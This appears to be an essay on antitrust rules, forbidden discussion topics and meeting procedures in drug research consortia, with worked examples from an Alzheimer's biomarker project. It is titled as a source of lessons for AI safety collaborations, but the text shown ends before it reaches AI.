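# Antitrust guidelines and meeting protocols in drug research consortia, and what AI safety collaborations could take from them

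## Why rival drug companies need rules before they meet

Drug companies that compete to sell medicines also do some of their research together. They pool data on how a disease progresses, compare blood tests for it, or agree on a common format for clinical trial plans. Much of this work runs through consortia, which are standing bodies in which several companies, often with public agencies and academics, carry out joint projects under shared rules. Because the members are rivals, their meetings come under antitrust law (in Europe, competition law), which prohibits agreements and conduct that restrict competition. In response, the consortia have written policies, listed forbidden subjects, brought lawyers to meetings and had projects legally reviewed. Companies that build the most capable AI models face the same law when they want to do safety research together, and the drug consortia have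 about twenty years of experience with it.

### Three consortia

The Biomarkers Consortium started in 2006. A biomarker is a measurable sign of what is happening in the body, such as the level of a protein in the blood. The Foundation for the National Institutes of Health (FNIH), a charity that Congress set up in 1990 to support the government's medical research agency, manages the consortium. FNIH lists four founders: itself, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines in the United States, and PhRMA, the trade association of the large drug companies. Companies pay jointly for particular projects. *Data sharing as the foundation of discovery* (2024) describes one in which researchers are comparing the best available blood tests for two proteins linked to Alzheimer's disease. Competing companies that are planning Alzheimer's trials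 can all use such a comparison to choose their tests.

The Critical Path Institute (C-Path) dates from 2005. Its slides describe it as an independent nonprofit formed in response to the FDA's Critical Path Initiative, a program to improve how companies test new drugs. *Pre-Competition*, by the legal scholars Contreras and Vertinsky (2016), says instead that the FDA formed it. The FDA and its parent department supply 54 percent of C-Path's budget of about $36 million. C-Path brings together groups of companies, academics and officials to work on particular diseases, such as Parkinson's and tuberculosis. Each project aims to produce a tool, such as a better way of measuring whether a drug works, that American, European and Japanese regulators will formally accept.

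Ten large drug companies founded TransCelerate BioPharma in 2012. It now has 18 members, still all companies, though regulators and patient groups work with it. By its own figure, its members spend more than $130 billion a year on bringing medicines to market. It works on how companies run trials, not on the biology, and says it has more than 600 practical tools and resources, such as a common template for trial protocols.

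None of the three sells a drug, but the people at their meetings work for companies that do, and they know their employers' trial schedules, budgets and plans.

### How talk becomes an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the American antitrust statute of 1890, forbids any contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Article 101 of the EU treaty forbids agreements between companies, decisions by their associations, and "concerted practices" whose object or effect is to restrict competition. Both provisions require at least two parties, so a company can cancel a drug program on its own without breaking either, but it may break both if it arranges with another company for each to cancel a program.

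An illegal agreement between rivals need not be written or even explicit. In *American Tobacco v. United States* (1946), the Supreme Court held that no formal agreement is necessary and that a jury can infer a conspiracy from how the companies dealt with one another. Similar behavior alone does not prove an agreement, since rivals may be reacting to the same market. A plaintiff needs more evidence, such as a meeting at which the rivals discussed the matter. European law makes the inference easier. In *T-Mobile Netherlands* (2009), a case about Dutch mobile operators who had discussed cutting their payments to dealers, the Court of Justice held that a single meeting can be enough, and that the law presumes a company that stays active in the market uses what it heard, unless the company proves otherwise.

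Suppose a scientist mentions at a consortium meeting that her company is about to give up on a class of Alzheimer's drugs, and a rival cuts back its own program a few months later. Nobody promised anything, and the rival may have had good scientific reasons. But a lawyer looking for evidence of an agreement can now point to when and where the meeting took place and who attended.

Exchanging information can also be unlawful even when companies have not agreed what to do with it. The Supreme Court condemned such an exchange in *United States v. Container Corporation* (1969), where makers of cardboard boxes had told each other their latest prices on request but had never agreed to keep to a price. The main concern is competitively sensitive information, which means non-public facts, such as prices, costs or development plans, that would help a rival predict or match a company's decisions. Contreras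 and Vertinsky report that, under guidelines on collaboration that the American agencies issued in 2000 and withdrew in December 2024, current facts were considered riskier than old ones, and facts about one company riskier than combined figures. Under those guidelines, sharing technology and know-how could be a legitimate part of joint research, while sharing prices, marketing or product plans pointed toward collusion. This distinction is hard to maintain in conversations between drug companies, because a scientific detail such as a trial's start date can also tell a competitor about a product plan.

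A company's legal risk depends on which test a court applies to its conduct. American courts condemn some agreements outright, or "per se", chiefly those to fix prices, limit output or divide up markets. The plaintiff does not have to prove that such an agreement caused harm, and good intentions are no defense. Courts judge other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. They consider what the parties intended, how far they gave up independent decisions, what information they exchanged, how long the arrangement lasts, their market share, and what consumers gain. European law similarly distinguishes restrictions "by object" from restrictions "by effect", and Article 101 also exempts agreements that advance technical progress if consumers get a fair share of the benefit.

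Joint research nearly always gets the milder treatment. Contreras and Vertinsky expect courts to apply the rule of reason to almost any collaboration the drug industry would call precompetitive, and the 2000 guidelines described most research collaborations as good for competition. Under those guidelines, the agencies would generally not challenge a collaboration if its members together held no more than a fifth of the affected market, or if at least three comparable independent research efforts remained outside it. But a consortium that includes most of the large companies in a field is unlikely to meet either test.

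The milder treatment also covers only the research, not everything the participants do while they are together. If two members agree to divide a market during a coffee break at a biomarker meeting, a court will judge that agreement as it would judge one made outside the consortium. This is the basic reason for having rules about meetings as well as projects.

### Competition before there is a product

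In 1996, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American antitrust law alongside the Department of Justice, took the view that companies can be competitors even when they are years away from a product. Two Swiss drug companies, Ciba-Geigy and Sandoz, had agreed to merge into Novartis in a deal worth $63 billion. Both were developing gene therapies, which treat disease by modifying genes in a patient's cells; Ciba did so through its 46.5 percent stake in the Californian firm Chiron. Nobody was selling a gene therapy yet, and the FTC expected the first products by 2000. It still charged that the merger would harm competition.

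In its *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order to Aid Public Comment*, the FTC alleged that gene therapy research and development was a market in itself, alongside four markets for specific treatments. Ciba and Sandoz were two of very few organizations with the patents, staff and facilities to bring a gene therapy to patients. Once merged, they would probably combine their research and drop or slow parallel projects. They would also have less reason to license their patents, because before the merger a researcher who couldn't reach a deal with one company could often go to the other.

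The settlement let the merger proceed, but the companies had to license key patents to a competitor, Rhône-Poulenc Rorer, and offer other patents at low royalties to any gene therapy developer. An independent auditor had to collect and add up the royalty payments so that Novartis could not work out its competitors' sales from them. Consortia now do something similar with their members' data.

Commissioner Mary Azcuenaga dissented from the gene therapy part of the order, which the FTC made final in 1997. She wanted Novartis to sell one of the two gene therapy businesses. She argued that licensing left the company free to combine the two approaches, although the "diversity of research projects" was part of the competition worth preserving (FTC, 1997). The majority (Pitofsky, Steiger and colleagues) replied in their *Separate Statement* that a forced sale would disrupt research already under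 way. The two sides disagreed about the remedy, but both assumed that two separate research programs were worth more to the public than one, even before either had produced a treatment.

How far this case applies to consortia is debatable. It ended in a settlement, so no court tested the theory, and it arose under merger law, where the companies were combining permanently. According to Contreras and Vertinsky, the authorities have used the idea of a research and development market mainly against mergers and have paid much less attention to collaborations. The idea surprised a number of observers in 1996, according to BioCentury's *The FTC's rationale; Who owns what; Treatment IDE proposal online*, though the FTC told the newsletter that its approach was not new. The Department of Justice had objected in 1993 to the sale of General Motors' transmission business partly because it feared a loss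 of research. An agency that protects competition in research also has to guess which research will matter, and the FTC's forecast was badly off. The FDA did not approve its first gene therapy until 2017.

The same reasoning still applies to consortia. Contreras and Vertinsky point out that joint research can reduce the number of independent lines of inquiry, and one of the lines that members abandon might have been the best. If a project team drifts from "here is what we will study together" to "so there is no point in each of us pursuing the alternative", it causes the same harm in a different way.

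### "Precompetitive" has no legal force

Companies call research precompetitive when they are willing to share its results with rivals. C-Path advertises itself as precompetitive neutral ground, and a paper on cancer research, *The need for a network to establish and validate predictive biomarkers* (2017), places the Biomarkers Consortium's projects in a "pre-competitive space". But people use the term too loosely for it to settle these questions. Among the definitions that Contreras and Vertinsky collected, one depends on how early the research is, another on whether the data give anyone an advantage, and a third only on whether the participants normally compete.

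Their main finding is that the term "precompetitive" has no standing in American antitrust law. In the law up to 2016, they could find no statute, regulation, agency guidance, consent decree or judgment that recognizes precompetitive activity or tries to define it. Yet companies and public agencies increasingly act as if there were a safe harbor, a rule that exempts a defined kind of conduct from challenge. This does not make the collaborations illegal, but each is judged under ordinary antitrust analysis.

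In 2014 the NIH, the FDA, ten drug companies and several charities formed the Accelerating Medicines Partnership to search together for drug targets, the molecules in the body that a drug acts on, in Alzheimer's disease, diabetes, rheumatoid arthritis and lupus. The NIH argued that the project should raise no antitrust concerns, because the research was early and "pre-competitive" and all the results would be public. Publishing the results is a strong reason, since companies outside the partnership get the findings too, and members may use them in their own programs only after publication. Calling the research pre-competitive is a very weak reason after *Ciba-Geigy*. Choosing targets is close to the core of what drug companies compete on, and ten companies that work from one shortlist may try fewer independent approaches than ten that each drew up their own. They may also waste less money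 on hopeless targets, which was the NIH's purpose. The rule of reason requires weighing those two effects against each other, and labeling the research "pre-competitive" leaves that undone.

Contreras and Vertinsky think the label "precompetitive" lets harmful early-stage collaborations go ahead without proper scrutiny and deters companies from later-stage ones that would do good. Contreras was counsel to two genetics consortia, the SNP Consortium and the international Serious Adverse Events Consortium. Both relied partly on the idea that their work was precompetitive or open to all, but each also adopted an antitrust policy and notified the government under a statute written for joint research.

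### What a notification gives

That statute began as a response to fears in the early 1980s that antitrust suits would deter companies from joint research. Its present form, the U.S. Congress's *National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993*, gives two main protections to a "joint venture", a term wide enough to cover most of what a research consortium does. First, courts must judge the venture by its reasonableness and may not treat it as illegal per se. This protection is automatic, but the second applies only if the venture has notified the government. It limits a private plaintiff who wins an antitrust case to collecting the loss itself, plus interest and legal costs, when American law normally awards three times the loss. A proven injury of $10 million would then cost the defendants roughly $10 million instead of $30 million.

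To get the second protection, a venture must file with both the Department of Justice and the FTC within 90 days of signing its written agreement, listing its members and describing its nature and objectives. According to the Department of Justice's *Filing a Notification Under the NCRPA*, the venture must file again within 90 days of any change in its membership or objectives. The government then publishes a short notice in the Federal Register, its daily gazette, with the members' names and a rough description of what they are doing.

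For example, the Pistoia Alliance, a consortium of drug companies and their technology suppliers, first filed in May 2009 and was still filing in January 2026. The Department of Justice's *Notice Pursuant to the National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993* (2026) is little more than a page long. It lists six new members, mostly consultancies and software firms, and two that have left, including the Belgian drug company Galapagos, and records that the planned activity has not changed. It does not cover what the members discuss.

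Filing a notification gives companies less protection than they might hope. The government does not approve the venture by publishing the notice, and it can still sue or prosecute. The limit on damages covers only conduct within the scope of the notification. The statute also excludes some conduct from its definition of a joint venture. Members may not exchange information about costs, sales, prices or marketing under that definition unless the venture reasonably requires it. Nor may they restrict one another's other research, unless they need to do so to stop someone misappropriating what members contributed or what the venture produced. Agreements to allocate a market are also excluded. Contreras and Vertinsky write that a venture may divide markets if its purpose reasonably requires it, but the statute contains no such exception. Members who engage in excluded conduct lose both the automatic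 protection and the protection they filed for, when they are most likely to need them.

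## What the written policies say and which topics they forbid

Neither the statute nor a notification protects members who swap prices or divide up markets, so consortia rely on their own rules to keep such conduct out of their meetings. The basic document is an antitrust policy, which usually centers on a prohibited discussion list of subjects that participants may not raise with one another.

### Who drafts a policy and whom it binds

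The Biomarkers Consortium negotiated its antitrust policy in advance. According to Wholley (2010), in *Precompetitive Collaboration in Biomedicine*, the negotiators were lawyers or senior officials from FNIH, the NIH, the FDA, PhRMA and the Biotechnology Industry Organization (BIO), the trade association for biotechnology companies. They also agreed on policies for intellectual property and data sharing, grants and contracts, confidentiality, and conflicts of interest, so each team had to settle only the terms specific to its project. By early 2010 the consortium had 52 contributing members, including 22 companies, and projects would have started slowly if that many legal departments had debated the basic rules every time.

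Two of the five negotiators represented industry, so the companies helped write their own restrictions. The NIH and the FDA also took part, but neither enforces antitrust law, so their agreement to a policy does not stop the Department of Justice or the FTC from objecting to what members do under it.

In 2010 the Biomarkers Consortium's policies were on its website. Web searches no longer turn up its antitrust policy, so the policy's length and list of forbidden topics remain unclear. The consortium's eight-page *General Intellectual Property and Data Sharing Principles* (2020) mentions the antitrust policy as a separate document but doesn't repeat its contents. The principles do show how the consortium binds people to its rules in general. They apply to members that pay annual dues, companies that contribute to projects, and individuals from universities, patient groups and elsewhere who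 make a substantial contribution and appear on a membership roster. All of them agree to carry out the principles, and newcomers to a project team must agree before joining. Federal agencies take part under federal law and policy. Each team also makes a binding agreement about who will own its data and inventions.

The antitrust policy probably covers the same people. It would be much weaker if it bound only the companies, because a professor who advises two rivals can pass a development plan from one to the other as easily as an employee can.

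C-Path's policy is just as hard to find. Coon and Romero's slides for a C-Path meeting in April 2026, *Welcome to the 2026 Clinical Outcome Assessment Program Annual Meeting* (2026), offered companies, patients, academics and regulators a "pre-competitive neutral environment". The slides included a disclaimer about presenters' personal views, a copyright notice and a request to silence phones, but no antitrust reminder. The first day ended with a 90-minute networking reception, where rivals could talk without an agenda. C-Path may well cover antitrust elsewhere, for example in a spoken reminder or in the agreements companies sign when they join one of its groups. Its groups do set other terms of membership. Pink Sheet's *Critical Path Consortium To Allow Patents But Preserve Access For Partners* reports that the Predictive Safety Testing Consortium lets companies patent testing methods that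 come out of the collaboration, provided they give the other members access.

No antitrust policy for TransCelerate turned up either. A partial index of its website includes a privacy policy but no antitrust page. This is weak evidence that no policy exists, since an organization made up entirely of rival companies would usually have one, and TransCelerate could keep it in its bylaws or in an agreement that only members see.

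Sanofi's own rules are easier to find. Pharmaceutical Commerce's *New nonprofit, TransCelerate, brings 10 biopharma companies together to accelerate drug development* lists the French drug company among TransCelerate's ten founders. In *Collective initiatives among competitors*, Sanofi sets out guidelines for taking part in trade associations, working groups, think tanks and consortia, and recognizes that such initiatives can run through informal channels, such as WhatsApp groups. A Sanofi scientist at a TransCelerate meeting must therefore follow Sanofi's rules, whatever TransCelerate's are. This second layer is useful because a company can discipline its own staff, while a consortium can do little to another organization's employee beyond asking that person to leave.

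The IQ Consortium, a similar research body in which more than 50 companies work on technical problems in drug development, describes its board and conditions of membership on its website but does not set out antitrust rules there, even though its members take part in industry surveys and benchmarking, in which companies compare how they work. Searches also do not readily turn up antitrust policies for the Pistoia Alliance, the Health and Environmental Sciences Institute (which runs joint research on safety), or the European Union's Innovative Health Initiative.

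The nearest published substitutes come from health care trade associations and professional societies. These groups bring competitors together, though mostly for purposes other than joint research, and some of their policies apply broadly. The British drug industry association's *Competition law rules and procedures* (ABPI) covers staff, visitors and guests at all its meetings, and warns that the association and participating companies can both be liable. The Association for Molecular Pathology's *Antitrust Compliance* (2023) tells members that the law may treat them as competitors even if they practice in different areas, a warning that scientists who think of one another as colleagues may need more than salespeople do.

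### Four sentences or a full list

PACT, a consortium at Tufts University, studies decentralized clinical trials, in which patients participate partly from home. Its *Anti-Trust Statement* has four sentences and fewer than 100 words. The statement describes PACT as a pre-competitive collaboration, outlines what it studies, and commits it to strict compliance with American antitrust law. PACT also promises to publish its results and make its agreed definitions accessible, and the participating organizations agree to "raise concern and collectively seek remediation" if they have doubts about a discussion or activity.

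The promise to publish is the most useful part, since outsiders get the findings too. The "pre-competitive" label and the commitment to obey antitrust law add little, because the law binds the members either way. The description of PACT's subject sets a boundary, but that boundary includes the "economic outcomes" of different ways of running trials. Members cannot tell from the description whether they may share what their companies pay for home nursing visits.

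The last sentence relies on participants to recognize a problem, which is difficult for a scientist with no legal training. It does not name anyone they could ask. It also leaves the problem to the group in which it arose, and a participant may hesitate to tell a dozen colleagues from other companies that their conversation looks illegal.

ISPOR, a professional society for researchers who study the costs and results of medical treatment, gives more practical guidance in its *Antitrust Compliance Statement of Policy*. The policy names forbidden subjects and tells participants to stop a risky discussion, seek a lawyer's advice or, if necessary, end the meeting.

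People may read four sentences before a meeting when they would not read ten pages, and a long list can suggest that anything missing from it is allowed. The National Foundation for Infectious Diseases (NFID)'s *Antitrust Policy* addresses this by stating that its list is not exhaustive. But readers then have to use their own judgment about unlisted topics, as they would under PACT's statement. A list is most helpful where it lets a scientist recognize a forbidden subject without working out whether discussing it would break the law.

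### What the lists forbid

The older style of list starts with prices. *Association Antitrust Reminders and Meeting Guidelines*, a two-page model for trade associations, forbids talk of companies' individual prices, price changes, discounts, credit terms, warranties and rebates, "whether seriously or in jest". Including jokes makes sense, because a joke can look different when a lawyer reads it aloud years later.

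A scientist at a biomarker meeting rarely knows what her company will charge for a drug that does not exist yet. Prices are more likely to come up in a discussion of government policy. NFID allows members to discuss public rules on pricing as long as they keep to policy and advocacy. For example, they could discuss how a government should pay for new Alzheimer's drugs, but not what any member plans to charge for one.

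Costs and wages are closer to a researcher's daily work. The National Restaurant Association's *Antitrust Policy & Guide* lists both as forbidden topics because they can affect prices. In drug research, the equivalents would be what a company pays a hospital for each trial patient and what it pays its statisticians. Drug companies hire from the same pool of specialists, and American authorities treat agreements between employers to hold down pay much like price-fixing. A project team seldom needs this information from individual members, so a flat ban barely hinders its work.

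Rules about customers are meant to stop rivals from dividing a market. Innovative Medicines Canada's *Competition Guidelines Regarding Meetings*, written for an association of drug companies, forbids discussions that could have the purpose or effect of allocating customers. A research team has no customers, but it could divide a future market by disease or type of patient, with one company taking early Alzheimer's and another the late stage. Scientists might describe this as avoiding duplication, and a list of forbidden topics that mentions only customers might not stop them.

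The Canadian guidelines also forbid discussions that could exclude suppliers. Suppliers need more attention in a research consortium than in many trade associations. In 2010 the Biomarkers Consortium's members included drug companies as well as Meso Scale Discovery and Metabolon, which sell laboratory tests or testing services to such companies. When a consortium like this compares several tests, its results will help some suppliers and hurt others. That is acceptable if the team publishes its methods and each company decides independently what to buy. If the drug companies agree to buy only the winning test, they have organized a boycott of the other test makers.

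NFID prohibits boycotts and any discussion of them, including blacklists and unfavorable reports about particular companies. Taken literally, this rule would prevent a biomarker team from reporting that a company's test is unreliable, even though finding that out may be the purpose of the project. A research consortium therefore needs a narrower rule, which could let the team report its measurements made under an agreed protocol but forbid members to discuss whether they will keep doing business with the company.

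Some lists also cover research and development. ISPOR forbids participants from discussing "specific R&D, sales or marketing plans" or a company's confidential product and development strategies. Innovative Medicines Canada forbids discussion of confidential future business strategies and plans, and its restrictions also apply to informal conversations before and after meetings. These rules are much closer to what a drug consortium needs than a list of discounts and credit terms.

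### Why a list built around prices falls short

The main antitrust risk in joint research is that rivals learn one another's development decisions or coordinate them. The scientist in the earlier example mentions that her company is about to give up on a class of Alzheimer's drugs. If the list of forbidden topics covered only prices, customers and suppliers, she could believe that she had followed the rules.

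The restaurant association's guide has a broader rule against sharing confidential, competitively sensitive information, which would forbid the remark. But she would have to recognize that her news is competitively sensitive. She may see it as a scientific judgment about a drug that did not work, and scientists learn to share negative results. ISPOR's ban on discussing specific research plans makes it much easier to see that the remark is forbidden.

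Adding research plans to the list creates a new difficulty, because consortia often exist to help companies with their trials. Wholley describes I-SPY 2, a breast cancer trial run through the Biomarkers Consortium, which planned to test up to 12 experimental drugs supplied by the companies and assign them according to the patients' biomarkers. Designing the trial required knowing which drugs were in it, so a complete ban on discussing members' development work would have made the trial impossible.

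A workable rule has to let the team discuss what the project needs and forbid the rest. The statute on research ventures applies the same test to cost and marketing information. In I-SPY 2, the team would need to know how a drug works, what dose patients should receive and what side effects to watch for, but not when the company hopes to start selling the drug or what it will do if the trial fails. Allowing an exception for what the project needs weakens the list of forbidden topics, however, because somebody has to judge what is needed, and the scientists who want the information are not the best people to decide.

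Companies can also align their research without revealing any secrets. Suppose a team reviews published studies of two Alzheimer's proteins, amyloid and tau, and concludes that tau is a poor target. That is ordinary science, but if the members then agree that none of them will work on tau, they have restricted competition, even though every fact they discussed was public. A ban on sharing confidential plans would not cover that agreement. Innovative Medicines Canada's *Competition Guidelines* mentions collusion to limit production, and the equivalent in research would be an agreement to limit what each company studies. A drug consortium's list of forbidden topics should explicitly include such agreements.

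Antitrust law covers more than agreements on price. Cleary Gottlieb's memo *DOJ Antitrust Division Warns About Product Fixing Risk* discusses a Supreme Court case about an Indiana dentists' association that forbade its members to send x-rays to insurers with claims. The ban concerned what service the dentists would provide, but the Court still found it unlawful in 1986 under the rule of reason. The memo also notes that courts generally judge the setting of technical standards by the same, milder test. A consortium therefore takes fairly little risk by publishing a common way to measure a protein, but more if its members promise one another to use no other method.

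Even a well-written list of forbidden topics cannot stop members from drawing conclusions about one another. In 2010, the Biomarkers Consortium's cancer committee included scientists from Pfizer, Merck, Novartis and AstraZeneca, and one of its criteria for choosing projects was whether a biomarker could be commercialized. A scientist who argues hard for a particular marker may reveal that her company has a drug that the marker would be useful for.

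Funding decisions give similar hints. The PROOF Centre's *Building Consortia for Enhanced Predictive, Diagnostic, and Therapeutic Care* (2011) reports that the consortium's executive committee approved a project on brain imaging for pain in February 2010. By March 2011 the consortium expected to drop it because too few funders were interested. Any company that saw who had declined to pay could guess who was not planning pain drugs, though the guess might be wrong, since companies turn down projects for many reasons. A consortium that needs funding cannot entirely hide its members' interest, but it could reduce the risk by having its own staff collect pledges privately and announce only whether the project had enough money.

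### Ten items for an Alzheimer's project

Suppose several drug companies plan to compare blood tests for Alzheimer's disease. The Biomarkers Consortium has run similar projects. According to the PROOF Centre's slides, it launched a study of Alzheimer's markers in blood plasma in 2008 and one of markers in spinal fluid in 2010. Both used samples from the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative, a study that government institutes and about 20 companies jointly funded. Another project, which began in December 2009, combined data on patients who received a placebo in the companies' own trials.

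Team members propose ten items for the next meeting. The consortium's antitrust counsel could sort them as follows, though another lawyer might be stricter about some items in the middle group.

| Proposed item | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the accuracy of five blood tests on samples from the shared study | Allowed | The work is scientific, the team will publish the results, and each company remains free to choose any test. |
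| Agree how the project's laboratories will collect, freeze and ship blood | Allowed | The laboratories need a common method to get comparable results, and it binds nobody outside the project. |
| Ask FDA officials what evidence they would need to accept a blood marker in trials | Allowed | Every member hears the same answer. Companies should keep their own pending applications out of the discussion. |
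| Combine placebo data from members' finished trials | Allowed after legal review | The data can show how the disease progresses, but also how quickly a company recruits patients and how many drop out. A lawyer has to check what the team needs and whether anyone could identify the source. |
| Add blood samples from patients who took members' experimental drugs | Allowed after legal review | The results could tell rivals whether a drug is working before its owner has published anything. |
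| Recommend one of the five tests for use in future trials | Allowed after legal review | A shared recommendation can save time, but it affects the makers of the other tests. The criteria must be open and members must remain free to ignore the advice. |
| Negotiate a single price with a laboratory for the project's own samples | Allowed after legal review | The project needs a contract. The negotiation must not spread to what each company pays for its separate trials. |
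| Go round the table so that each company can say when its next trial will start | Forbidden | These are individual future plans, and the comparison of tests does not depend on them. |
| Agree which companies will focus on early disease and which on late disease | Forbidden | The companies would be dividing a future market between them. |
| Agree to stop using a laboratory that charges too much | Forbidden | This is a joint boycott, and the companies would be using it to push down a supplier's price. |

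A price-based list would clearly cover the last item and should raise questions about the joint contract with the laboratory. It would be less useful for the trial dates and the division between early and late disease, the two items most likely to reduce the number of separate research programs. ISPOR's wording covers the trial dates. To cover the division of patients as well, the consortium would need to forbid members from allocating diseases, patient groups or lines of research.

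The team may have a legitimate need for some of the forbidden information, which it could meet in another way. For example, it might want the trial dates to estimate how many test kits companies will need. An outside statistician could instead ask each company privately how many kits it expects to need and report only the total. Enough companies would have to answer to keep each figure private, because if only two did, each could subtract its own figure from the total and learn the other's.

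Discussion of a permitted topic can also stray into a forbidden one. The spinal fluid project included measurements of BACE, an enzyme that helps to produce amyloid. Merck, Eli Lilly and AstraZeneca later took drugs that block this enzyme into large trials. Measuring BACE in samples from a shared study raises little concern. But a scientist from one of those companies might ask how far the enzyme has to fall before patients are likely to benefit. That is a sensible question for the project, and the answer may be in the published literature. If a scientist at a rival company answers from her own unpublished trial, though, she may reveal the dose her company has chosen. The agenda would look the same whether her answer came from published or unpublished results, so someone at the meeting has to recognize the difference and stop her before she answers.

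## Running the meeting: agenda, counsel, opening statement and minutes

The British and Canadian drug industry associations, ABPI and Innovative Medicines Canada, have published meeting rules that divide that job among their staff, the chair and everyone else present. ABPI last reviewed its rules in July 2026, and Innovative Medicines Canada in January 2025. Their members meet mainly to discuss government policy, so the rules are written for meetings where nobody needs to talk about a drug in development. A research consortium can borrow the steps but has to adapt them to scientific discussions. Suppose the team comparing Alzheimer's blood tests has called a two-hour meeting, and the BACE measurements are on the agenda.

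### Clearing the agenda

Both associations require every meeting to have a legitimate purpose and a written agenda circulated in advance. People can then remove a bad item before anyone discusses it, which matters because rivals can't forget when a scientist's next trial starts once she has told them. The chair can also point to the agenda if the discussion strays from it.

Neither association requires a lawyer to clear the agenda. ABPI's Legal Director looks at an item if someone who has received the agenda raises a concern, so this check depends on recipients reading it. Sanofi adds a check on the member's side by requiring its employees to refuse to attend if the organizer won't provide a clear agenda. They must also ask the organizer to remove any plainly anticompetitive item, ask what an item means if it merely looks suspicious, and tell the company's lawyers in either case.

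The wording of an agenda item can matter as much as its subject. C-Path's *eCOA Consortium Update* (2026) describes a forum for the owners of questionnaires that measure how patients feel and function in drug trials. Companies need a license to use many of these questionnaires, and the forum aims to make licensing easier. Its first two meetings dealt with processing times and sample copies, and its list of upcoming topics includes "Negotiations" and "Pricing…etc". The list is not an agenda and does not show that anyone discussed prices improperly. The owners might only want to explain to trial sponsors what a license fee usually covers, or they might compare what they charge. A lawyer would ask which they meant and reword the item to rule out the other.

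The Alzheimer's team would have more trouble with an agenda item called "Member updates", which invites each company to report on its own program. An item called "Progress of the project's sample shipments, by laboratory" would cover what the team needs to know.

If a lawyer charges $600 an hour and takes half an hour to review an agenda, the review costs $300. The organizers also have to settle the items some days ahead, so a scientist can't easily add a result that came in yesterday. This is a real loss in research, and one reason organizers add an open item at the end. The Health and Environmental Sciences Institute (HESI), whose members include drug companies, set aside the last ten minutes of a one-hour assembly of member representatives for "Open Discussion" (HESI, 2014). A year later, its agenda left ten minutes out of 45 for "Other Business/Discussion" (HESI, 2015). These assemblies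 elected trustees and heard business news, so the risk was probably small. On a project team's agenda, the same item would let in almost anything. ABPI's rule against going beyond the agenda does little good if the agenda includes "other business". The Canadian rule is looser anyway, since it says only that discussion should not "generally" stray.

The team could ask people to send in items for "any other business" two days before the meeting, or postpone new subjects until the next one.

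### Reading the antitrust statement

Innovative Medicines Canada requires someone to hand out its rules and read a competition law statement aloud before official business begins. ABPI has no such requirement. If nobody gives a reminder at a meeting, Sanofi's employees must formally ask for one.

An opening statement can help newcomers. It also makes it easier for a junior scientist to interrupt a senior one, by referring to what everybody heard at the start of the meeting, and it leaves evidence that the organizers took the law seriously. The Canadian text has fewer than 200 words and takes little more than a minute to read aloud, so a participant in 24 meetings a year would spend about half an hour listening to it.

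However, the Canadian text is too general to help much with a scientific conversation. It tells people to avoid communications that might raise concerns under the Competition Act and refers them to two other documents, but it doesn't name any forbidden topics. Someone who listens to the statement but ignores the handout won't learn what the rules are.

People stop noticing even a good statement when it is repeated. In *Agenda Items and Notes (including all relevant links)*, from the technology consortium ToIP, the antitrust notice shares a five-minute slot with starting the recording, welcoming people, introducing new members and reviewing the agenda. A printed statement is even easier to ignore. A HESI briefing book (2020), which lists the trustees for 2013, has an antitrust policy on page 75, after the mission statement, the trustees and the staff. The policy covers what members may discuss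 but has no rules on agendas, minutes or lawyers.

A statement written for the project should work better. *Incident stroke among Ghanaians with hypertension and diabetes*, a paper from a project funded by MSD, Novartis, Pfizer, Sanofi and the Gates Foundation, prints an undertaking in which the four companies promised, among other things, not to discuss prices or marketing strategy for any product related to the project. The Alzheimer's team could open its meeting similarly: "We will be discussing BACE results from the shared study today. Please do not bring in unpublished results from your own company's trials." The lawyer who clears the agenda could write this in a few minutes, and people would have more reason to listen because the statement would change with the agenda.

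### Whether a lawyer should attend

Neither ABPI nor Innovative Medicines Canada requires a lawyer at meetings. ABPI makes one of its representatives responsible for compliance at each meeting. Innovative Medicines Canada says its representative should be present, and makes the chair responsible if the representative can't come. Sanofi tells employees to consider asking for a competition lawyer when the agenda includes a particularly sensitive subject or the conversation is likely to drift.

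If a lawyer attends, she can answer a legal question immediately, whereas a team without one would have to postpone it. But scientists may speak less freely in front of her, or rely on her to catch every problem and take her silence as approval. She may also miss a problem, because after 15 uneventful meetings about how to freeze blood samples, she is likely to have stopped paying attention when the conversation turns to doses.

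If a project team holds 24 two-hour meetings a year and a lawyer charges $600 an hour, having one lawyer at every meeting costs $28,800 a year. The table compares this with other arrangements at the same rate, assuming four two-hour board meetings a year and excluding travel and preparation. An hour of preparation for each team meeting would add $14,400 to the first row.

| Arrangement | Hours a year | Cost a year |
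|---|---|---|
| One lawyer at all 24 team meetings | 48 | $28,800 |
| One lawyer at the four board meetings only | 8 | $4,800 |
| One lawyer who spends half an hour on each team agenda and attends the four board meetings and six of the team meetings | 32 | $19,200 |
| A consortium lawyer and one lawyer from each of ten members at all 24 team meetings | 528 | $316,800 |

A large consortium can afford the first arrangement. With ten project teams, it would pay $288,000 a year, about 0.6 percent of the roughly $48 million that Coon and Romero give as C-Path's latest audited funding. A small consortium with one or two projects may find even $28,800 hard to justify.

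An illegal agreement among directors would probably do the most damage, because they can commit their companies and often know their budgets and plans. That is a reason to have a lawyer at board meetings, but the scientists on the project team are the ones who know trial designs, doses and early results. If one of them reveals her company's dose while answering the BACE question, a lawyer who attends only board meetings will find out weeks later, if at all.

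The third arrangement seems the best value. The lawyer sees every agenda and can pick out the team meetings she needs to attend, such as those where members bring new trial data, compare suppliers or plan follow-up studies. For the others, she has to be reachable by phone during the meeting. If she doesn't reply until the next morning, the team will have to postpone the item or risk discussing it without her advice.

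It also matters whose lawyer attends, because the consortium's antitrust counsel represents the consortium, not its members, and could not advise two members in a dispute over what one of them had said. Innovative Medicines Canada tells members to get independent advice from their own counsel and adds that its guidelines do not replace a company's compliance program. The *Antitrust Guidelines* of OASIS, a technology standards body, likewise make each member responsible for finding its own lawyer.

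A company's own lawyer has another advantage, because she can find out what the company has kept secret. The consortium's lawyer may hear a scientist mention a dose and not know whether it comes from a journal article or an unpublished trial. But if every member sends a lawyer, the meeting has a dozen lawyers, each protecting one company, at more than ten times the cost of having one. It would be cheaper for each member's counsel to spend 15 minutes with its scientist before a sensitive meeting, going over what the scientist may disclose, and for only the consortium's counsel to attend.

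### Stopping a discussion

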